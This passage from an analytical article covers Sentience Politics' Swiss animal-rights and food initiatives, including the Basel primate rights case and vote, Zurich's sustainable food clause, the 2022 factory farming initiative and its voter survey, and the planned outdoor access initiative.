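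Glaser (2021), in *BGer 1C_105/2019*, welcomed the result but found the court's treatment of the misleading explanation inconsistent with an earlier ruling. The court had kept an initiative on school textbooks from the ballot because its explanation targeted Islam, although its text was neutral. In the primate case, the judges said that the misleading explanation affected only the clause's scope, not its direction. Glaser could find no workable difference between the two cases and wanted courts to judge initiatives by their text alone.

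### What the clause would have changed in Basel

The clause would have had almost no immediate effect. It would have bound the university and the public hospitals, but neither kept primates, and the University of Basel had never experimented on them. It would not have directly bound the drug companies or Basel Zoo, which is a private company with about 1,250 private shareholders.

Basel's laboratories no longer kept primates by the time the first court ruled on the initiative in January 2019. In the late 1980s, the companies Ciba, Roche and Sandoz kept more than 1,000 monkeys in the city. Novartis closed its primate facility at the end of 2016 and Roche followed at the end of 2018, according to the cantonal government's report on the initiative, *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Grundrechte für Primaten»* (2021). After that, only the zoo and Lange Erlen, a small animal park, still kept primates.

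Indirect effects were harder to predict. Glaser and Lehner pointed out that cantonal officials decide on permits for animal experiments, including those by private companies. They thought that officials would have to consider the new rights in every decision and might give more weight to a primate's life and integrity. But federal law would still allow experiments, and officials could not impose stricter rules on companies than it permits. On this reading, the rights would have been much weaker than the position paper promised, since experiments on primates could have continued after officials had weighed these interests. The Federal Supreme Court left the question of indirect effects open.

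The zoo faced similar uncertainty. Its director told Renninger and Buch that it had killed fifteen primates in 2015, eleven in 2016 and three in 2017. Most were killed for medical reasons, but one in 2015 and two in 2016 were killed to control numbers. The government warned that a right to life might make any active killing unlawful, even when medically necessary. That seems unlikely, because the state can restrict a right to life and the position paper objected to arbitrary killing. Killing healthy animals to control numbers would have been much harder to defend, if the clause had applied to the zoo at all.

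### "Primatismus" and the foot in the door

Renninger and Buch accused the campaign of "Primatismus", a wider speciesism that favours primates over other sentient animals. Swiss animal protection law covers all vertebrates and some invertebrates, including octopuses and lobsters. They argued that singling out primates abandoned this general concern for animals that can feel. They also disputed the position paper's claim that primates recognise themselves in mirrors, because researchers had found this in only five of more than 400 primate species, one of which apparently needed training.

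The criticism of the mirror test is fair, but it weakens the case for primate rights less than it seems to, because an animal need not recognise its reflection to feel pain. The charge of inconsistency is more serious, because an organisation that regards species as morally irrelevant was asking for rights based on membership of a biological order. Fasel and colleagues had anticipated this charge. They wrote that they drew the line at primates purely for practical reasons, that other animals with the relevant interests also need rights, and that societies have always extended rights gradually.

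The reply preserves the principle but raises the question of what would come next. Sentience Politics' *Political initiative fundamental rights for primates*, a 2016 post on the EA Forum, called the initiative a "foot in the door" for more far-reaching demands. It argued that once some animals had rights, it would be easier to win similar rights for pigs, cows and chickens. Primates were a good place to start because voters could say yes without thinking about their own diet.

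Renninger and Buch considered this a hidden agenda, believing that the final aim was compulsory veganism and that voters in Basel had a right to know. They overstated their case by claiming that the position paper never mentions a wider aim, since it says that other animals need rights too. The paper does not mention plant-based diets, though Sentience Politics wrote elsewhere that a right to life for farm animals would imply them. Campaigning for a first step is not dishonest just because the campaigners want further ones, and voters would have had to approve any later initiative separately. Still, the campaigners could have been more open about where they hoped the initiative would lead.

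Renninger and Buch were more convincing about the choice of rights. The Great Ape Project, which Singer and the philosopher Paola Cavalieri started in 1993, demanded rights to life, liberty and freedom from torture for great apes. Sentience Politics left out liberty, which avoided a conflict with a popular zoo, and included all primates, which extended the proposal to laboratory monkeys. The proposal was therefore aimed mostly at drug research on primates, which was about to end in the canton.

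### The campaign and the vote

The initiative's new website went online on 30 April 2021. Backers of the initiative included the philosopher Markus Wild, the musician Jaël Malli and the ethicist Oliver Bendel. Robophilosophy's *Basic Rights for Primates* quotes Bendel as saying, "I am for human rights for humans and for animal rights for animals." The animal law foundation Tier im Recht also supported the initiative. Its lawyer Gieri Bolliger told the newspaper NZZ that fundamental rights would remove chimpanzees from humans' absolute control (Fontana, 2022, *Warum soll die Grenze zwischen Mensch und Tier sakrosankt sein?*).

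The official voter booklet, Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Primaten-Initiative*, printed both sides' arguments. The committee described primates as intelligent relatives with families, friendships and cultures, whose interests the law too often sacrifices to human uses. The committee asked for only two basic rights, and argued that giving animals rights would also change how people treat the planet.

The government answered that Switzerland already had one of the world's strictest animal protection laws and that anyone who wanted more protection should change the law at the federal level. It said the initiative would not help any primate then living in the canton, but would blur the line between humans and animals, put pressure on the zoo and send a bad signal to researchers. The Grand Council agreed by 55 votes to 25.

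These arguments do not contradict each other, because a clause with little legal force can still change how people think about rights, as the campaigners hoped it would. The deeper disagreement was about the basis of human rights. In its 2021 report the government feared that if rights depended on abilities, humans with fewer abilities could lose theirs. Fasel and colleagues thought that basing rights on the ability to suffer would make them safer, because infants and people with severe disabilities can suffer too. Their answer works for the two rights in the initiative, but less well for anyone who cannot feel at all, such as a person in a permanent coma, whom a right based simply on being human would still protect.

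On 13 February 2022 voters rejected the initiative by 38,150 votes to 12,895, with 25.3 percent in favour and a turnout of 51 percent. The count in Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Kantonale Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022* (2022) gives 27.0 percent support in the city of Basel, 15.8 percent in Riehen and 11.7 percent in Bettingen. Support was higher among city residents who voted in person, at 37.5 percent, but they cast only about 4 percent of the city's votes.

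The result was well below what Sentience Politics had expected. In its 2016 post, the organisation gave the initiative a decent chance of passing and expected a yes vote of over 35 percent even if it lost. To reach 35 percent, almost 5,000 more of the people who voted would have had to vote yes. The organisation cited two online polls with 62 and 84 percent in favour, though it acknowledged that they were not representative. It also relied on public opposition to experiments on primates, but by 2022 the companies had stopped those experiments in Basel, so voters were mostly deciding whether animals should have fundamental rights at all. Many who cared about animals evidently thought they should not, since voters in the same canton accepted the factory farming initiative seven months later.

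Sentience Politics budgeted 80,000 euros for collecting signatures and campaigning, mostly for wages. It set this budget before anyone knew that the case would be disputed for almost three years. The organisation got the public debate it wanted. According to a later update to the post, the 2020 judgment made the front pages of all the major Swiss newspapers.

### What the judgment left behind

The vote did not overturn the judgment. Glaser concluded that the way was now open in principle to extend fundamental rights to animals. He expected that a yes vote in Basel would lead to initiatives in other cantons, which might demand more rights for primates or the same rights for other animals. He also drew a broader lesson about symbolic laws from the court's trust in voters to recognise a largely symbolic proposal and decide whether they wanted it.

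Blattner and Fasel (2021), in *The Swiss Primate Case*, called the cantonal court's decision groundbreaking, especially its finding that cantons may extend rights "beyond the anthropological barrier". They were not neutral, as they acknowledged, because they had helped draft the initiative and advised its supporters in court. But Glaser, who had no such role, interpreted the Federal Supreme Court's judgment similarly.

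No court seems to have since relied on the judgment to recognise an animal's rights. The judgment allows cantons to create such rights but does not itself grant any, so its main use would be to defend another initiative against the claim that only humans can hold fundamental rights. Because the Basel clause never took effect, the courts have not had to decide how far it could have influenced permits for experiments or the killing of animals at the zoo.

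## Farm animals and public food: the municipal and federal initiatives

Most of Sentience Politics' initiatives have concerned farm animals. The first ones addressed what public kitchens serve, and later ones addressed how farmers keep their livestock.

### Plant-based food in public canteens

Between 2014 and 2016, Sentience Politics launched food initiatives in Basel, Zurich and Lucerne. It wanted more plant-based meals in publicly run kitchens, such as those in schools and care homes.

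The clearest result came in Zurich, where the campaign for "sustainable and fair food" began in 2015. According to Scharrer and Kubioka's *Die Ernährungspolitik der Stadt Zürich* ("The Food Policy of the City of Zurich", 2024), the initiative explicitly aimed to promote a plant-based diet. The city parliament drafted a counter-proposal, and Sentience Politics withdrew the initiative. On 26 November 2017, 60 percent of voters accepted the counter-proposal.

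As a result, article 10 of Zurich's municipal code obliges the city to promote environmentally friendly food and to inform people about how diet affects the global climate. The city then wrote a food strategy. Scharrer and Kubioka consider the clause the city's most important legal mandate on sustainable food, but it strengthened an existing policy, since Zurich's plans for cutting energy use already included food before the vote. Zurich's 2022 environmental strategy lists food as one of four main levers for sustainability, and the city's target of cutting indirect emissions by 30 percent depends partly on what people eat.

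The compromise had a drawback, because the clause mentions neither plants nor animals. A canteen can lower its emissions by replacing beef with chicken, but many more animals would die because each chicken yields so little meat. A climate-based food policy can therefore work against the aims of an organisation mainly concerned with animal suffering.

In October 2016 Sentience Politics took the idea to Berlin, together with the German vegetarian association Vebu and the Albert Schweitzer Foundation, an animal welfare group. Their petition in the district of Friedrichshain-Kreuzberg would have required all schools and the town hall to offer a vegan option every day. The petition needed signatures from 3 percent of the electorate, about 6,000 people, by April 2017. Canteen managers worried about the cost, and the district office estimated that a vegan meal would cost 1.25 euros more than a conventional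 one. The petition does not appear to have led to a vote.

Opponents called this "Vegan-Zwang", or forced veganism, and when the Zurich campaign began, the tabloid Blick asked in a headline whether it was now coming to the city. The demand was much milder. In Berlin the vegan dish would have been one option among others, and in Switzerland a municipal initiative could not have affected what people ate at home or in restaurants. The charge is slightly stronger where a kitchen cooks only one dish a day, since more plant-based food then means less meat for everyone who eats there.

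In 2026 Sentience announced plans to return to this work by identifying suitable cities, building local alliances and using public purchasing to increase the supply of plant-based food, according to its *How we are using this historic momentum for animals*.

### The papers on sustainable food and cultured meat

The arguments for the city initiatives came from the position paper on sustainable food that Vollmer, Germann and Mannino first published in 2014. It argues that animal farming emits greenhouse gases, pollutes water and uses a lot of land. It also links animal farming to poverty, because growing feed takes water and land and raises the price of staple foods. Other sections cover antibiotic resistance, pandemics, heart disease and the treatment of animals. The proposed remedies are comparatively modest: training cooks in plant-based cuisine, offering a wider range of plant-based dishes,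 and giving decision-makers better research and recommendations.

This breadth helps a campaign, because someone who does not care about chickens may still care about the climate. It also gives opponents more claims to dispute. The case on health, for example, is weaker than the case on land, since whether a plant-based diet is healthy depends on what is in it.

In a second paper, from June 2016, Sentience Politics recommended cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells without raising and slaughtering a whole animal. It argued that cultured meat would cause far less pain, need much less land and water, and be healthier to produce and eat. It asked for public and private money for academic research and for efforts to make the public aware of the technology.

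Ten years later, the claim about pain still looks strong. Its main weakness was that early producers fed the cells with serum from the blood of unborn calves, and several companies have since found ways to do without it. The claim about land is also plausible, because an animal uses much of its feed to stay alive and to grow parts that nobody eats. However, most estimates of the environmental effects come from models of large, unbuilt factories. The climate benefit, which is important to the wider argument for sustainable food, depends on clean electricity and on whether the cells can grow in a medium less purified than the pharmaceutical industry uses. If they cannot, cultured meat could produce more emissions than beef. Sterile production should reduce the need for antibiotics, but little is known about the long-term health effects of cultured meat because too few people have eaten it regularly.

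The paper was most over-optimistic about the market for cultured meat. By 2025 regulators in Singapore, the United States and Australia had approved some products, but companies sold them only in tiny amounts, and several American states had banned them. Voters therefore still have to choose between cheap meat and better conditions for animals.

### What the factory farming initiative would have changed

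Sentience Politics began collecting signatures for the federal initiative "No factory farming in Switzerland" in 2018. The committee submitted it on 17 September 2019 with 106,125 certified signatures.

The initiative defined factory farming as industrial animal husbandry that aims to produce animal products as efficiently as possible and systematically harms the animals' welfare. It would have written into the constitution that the dignity of farm animals includes a claim not to live in such conditions. The definition contains no numbers, so the practical effect would have come from four further provisions:

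- **Criteria:** The federal government would have had to set stricter rules on housing and care, access to the outdoors, slaughter, and the maximum group size per barn.
- **Minimum standard:** These rules would have had to be at least as strict as the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, the association of Swiss organic farmers.
- **Imports:** The government would have had to apply the requirements to imported animals and animal products, including foods with animal ingredients.
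- **Transition:** Farms could have had up to 25 years to convert.

The Federal Council agreed that the constitution should say more about animal welfare, but thought the initiative went too far. It drafted a direct counter-proposal that would have required animal-friendly housing, regular outdoor access and gentle slaughter, but left out the initiative's reference to Bio Suisse and its import rule. The National Council rejected the counter-proposal, as did the Council of States in March 2022. Voters therefore had to choose between the full initiative and no change.

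### The arguments before the vote

Supporters of the initiative ranged from Greens to individual politicians of the Swiss People's Party. The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Green Liberals recommended a yes vote, while the Centre, the Liberals (FDP) and the People's Party recommended a no. Sentience's *Our Initiative to abolish factory farming takes centre stage across Switzerland* describes how the organisation opened the voting campaign with a media conference in Bern on 11 July 2022.

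The government mainly objected that Switzerland already had some of the strictest animal protection laws in the world. According to the Swiss Federal Government's *Factory Farming Initiative*, the law protects animals' dignity and welfare however many a farmer keeps in one place. If so, Switzerland has no factory farming in the initiative's sense. Supporters pointed to barns with up to 27,000 chickens or 1,500 pigs. These figures show that "strict" is a comparison with other countries and is little evidence that the animals live well, though the figures do not prove that any particular animal suffers.

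The second objection was cost. The government expected farms to need more investment and to cost more to run, which would raise the price of meat, milk and eggs. It also thought that applying organic standards to everyone would reduce consumers' choice. The long transition period would have spread farmers' costs over time, and the standards would have covered only how farms kept animals, not how they grew their crops. Still, prices would probably have risen, since more space per animal costs money. The best reply is that keeping these products cheap already harms the animals.

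The import rule was the most difficult part of the initiative. The government argued that it would breach agreements with important trading partners and require expensive inspections of foreign farms. Without the rule, however, shops could have replaced Swiss meat with cheaper imported meat from animals kept in worse conditions.

Farmers' representatives added that consumers could already buy what the campaigners wanted. The Swiss Farmers' Union was still making this argument in 2026, when its spokeswoman Sandra Helfenstein told Tierwelt that farmers produce plenty of food under animal welfare labels but too few people buy it. That would leave animal welfare to the shopping decisions that Mannino had wanted to avoid by turning to the ballot. The argument also assumes that what people buy shows what they want the law to be. Someone may buy cheap chicken while it is available and still vote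 to ban its sale, much as people can support a tax they would not pay voluntarily.

### The result and the double majority

On 25 September 2022, 62.9 percent of voters rejected the initiative, on a turnout of 52.3 percent. More than a million people voted yes. Basel-Stadt was the only canton in favour, with 55.2 percent voting yes.

The initiative failed both parts of the double majority:

- **The people:** It won 37.1 percent and needed more than 50. About one in five of those who voted no would have had to change sides.
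- **The cantons:** It needed 12 of the 23 cantonal votes. Basel-Stadt has only half a vote, so the result was ½ to 22½.

The cities of Zurich and Bern also voted yes, but the rest of each canton outvoted them, so both cantons' full votes went to the no side. To change the constitution, Sentience would have had to persuade small towns and farming areas as well.

### Who voted how, and why

After the vote, the research institute gfs.bern surveyed 3,112 eligible voters for the federal government. Political outlook explained how people voted far better than age, sex or income did. On a 0-to-1 measure of association, position on the left-right scale scored 0.60 and sex 0.14. The shares below come from gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse September 2022* (2022).

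| Group | Voted yes (%) |
|---|---|
| Far left | 86 |
| Far right | 6 |
| Green supporters | 85 |
| Social Democratic supporters | 71 |
| Green Liberal supporters | 50 |
| Centre supporters | 19 |
| FDP and People's Party supporters | 8 to 10 |
| Women | 44 |
| Men | 30 |
| Aged 30 to 39 | 46 |
| Aged 70 and over | 27 |
| University-level education | 48 |
| Vocational training | 29 |
| Low trust in farmers | 63 |
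| Very high trust in farmers | 15 |

Household income made no significant difference, which is surprising because opponents attacked the proposal over food prices. The figures for smaller groups have a margin of error of about five points or more, so the gap between women and men is reliable, but a three-point difference between age groups may be due to chance.

When gfs.bern asked voters to explain their choice in their own words, 61 percent of yes voters first gave an ethical reason, usually animal welfare, and only 7 percent first gave the climate or the environment. Among no voters, 45 percent first said that the current rules were enough or that new ones would not work, and 17 percent mentioned higher prices or related fears, such as more shopping across the border.

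Asked about ready-made arguments, 48 percent of no voters agreed that factory-like fattening operations were unworthy of Swiss agriculture, and 64 percent of yes voters agreed that consumers would have to pay more. The two camps therefore agreed on more than the campaign suggested. They disagreed on whether the law needed tightening. Among no voters, 87 percent thought that it did not, a view that 81 percent of yes voters rejected.

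These answers suggest that many people who rejected the initiative did not approve of very large barns. The counter-proposal might have appealed to some of them if Parliament had allowed it onto the ballot. But it is easy to agree with a slogan in a survey, so the answers do not prove that a softer proposal would have passed.

The campaign probably changed few minds. Seventy-one percent of voters knew from the start how they would vote, and 90 percent found the proposal easy to understand.

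### The outdoor access initiative

In October 2025 Sentience announced a narrower proposal with the farm animal welfare organisation KAGfreiland, the animal law foundation Tier im Recht, and Four Paws. It would require the federal government to ensure that all farmed animals regularly get outdoors, to make the change socially acceptable, and to regulate imports in line with the same principle.

Several features of the new initiative look like responses to the 2022 defeat. It makes one easily pictured demand and does not mention organic standards. The committee includes farmers and a local politician from the People's Party, according to Schweizer Bauer's *Neue Initiative fordert Auslauf für alle Nutztiere* ("New Initiative Demands Outdoor Access for All Farm Animals"). The government's counter-proposal also included regular outdoor access. However, the initiative keeps the import rule, so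 the dispute over trade agreements remains.

The initiative is a general proposal, which leaves the wording to Parliament. Naomi Rey, Sentience's co-director, argued that this would break the political deadlock and give farmers, politicians and the public room to find workable solutions. The form has another advantage if Parliament rejects the idea, because the first popular vote then needs only a majority of voters, as Auslauf-Initiative's *Neue Volksinitiative fordert Auslauf für alle Tiere* (2025) ("New Popular Initiative Demands Outdoor Access for All Animals") points out. A majority of cantons would be required only in the later vote on the finished amendment. A repeat of the 2022 result would still leave the initiative almost 13 percentage points short in the first vote.

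The political scientist Thomas Milic was less enthusiastic, saying in 20 Minuten's *Volksinitiative fordert Auslauf für alle Nutztiere* (2025) ("Popular Initiative Demands Outdoor Access for All Farm Animals") that a committee using this form usually has to run two campaigns. The second campaign is a serious expense for an organisation of Sentience's size.

#### How many animals get outdoors?

The campaigners say that only about 15 percent of the more than 80 million animals on Swiss farms each year benefit from RAUS, a federal programme that pays farmers to give animals regular outdoor access. Official figures are much higher because they use livestock units, in which a dairy cow counts as one and a laying hen as a hundredth. If a farm lets 50 cows outside and keeps 5,000 hens indoors, half of its livestock units get outdoor access but only about 1 percent of its animals do.

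Counting animals makes more sense for anyone who thinks that each animal's interests matter. But the 15 percent figure measures participation in a programme, and some animals outside the programme may still get fresh air, so the committee's statement that the other 68 million spend their whole lives indoors goes beyond the evidence. The 80 million is also a yearly total. Chickens raised for meat live only a few weeks, so one barn holds several flocks a year, and far fewer than 80 million animals are alive on any one day.

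Swiss law does not require outdoor access for cattle in loose housing, where they can move around inside the barn. According to the campaigners, only about half of all pigs can go outside. Auslauf-Initiative also warned that Parliament was discussing looser rules for RAUS.

#### Talks with the farmers

The Swiss Farmers' Union said the new initiative, coming so soon after the 2022 vote, disrespected the will of the people. It again blamed weak demand for welfare labels. Laura Baumann, from the initiative committee, replied that this argument reduced the problem to individual purchases and ignored how the market works.

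The two sides were more cooperative in private. They had met repeatedly since the summer of 2025, and the union suggested ways to improve animal welfare under existing law. These talks delayed the collection of signatures, and in late May 2026 Baumann told Tierwelt that their outcome was still open.

The committee's bargaining position depends on whether the union believes the committee can collect 100,000 signatures. At the end of 2025 Sentience had pledges for over 75,000. By May 2026, Baumann said, more than 7,500 people had promised to collect over 300,000, an average of 40 each. That is a lot for volunteers, but the committee would reach its target if they collected a little over a third of what they promised. It had originally wanted 20,000 supporters before starting.

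In June 2026, Sentience announced in *Ready for the next step?* that the collection would begin in a few weeks. It is unclear whether the collection has since started or the talks have produced a deal. The first popular vote could take place in 2029 at the earliest.

#### The food vote of September 2026

The political climate has not improved since. On 27 September 2026, 72.5 percent of voters and every canton rejected the food initiative, a separate proposal by the campaigner Franziska Herren. It would have committed the federal government to aim for at least 70 percent net self-sufficiency in food, partly by promoting plant-based diets. Opponents again warned of "Vegan-Zwang" ("forced veganism"), although the initiative did not restrict what anyone could eat and its backers supported milk and meat from grassland. Schuller (2026), in *Ist das Nein zum «Vegan-Zwang» ein Ja zur vielfältigen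 Landwirtschaft?* ("Is the No to 'Forced Veganism' a Yes to Diverse Agriculture?"), asked what voters had actually rejected. Herren's complaint about how officials and the media had presented the text was still pending in early October.

The yes vote was almost ten percentage points lower than for the factory farming initiative, though the two proposals differed too much for a direct comparison. The slogan clearly works even against a proposal that bans no food. The outdoor access initiative is harder to attack this way because it concerns barns rather than diets. Its opponents can still argue that it would make meat and eggs more expensive, and in 2022 most people on both sides believed that.
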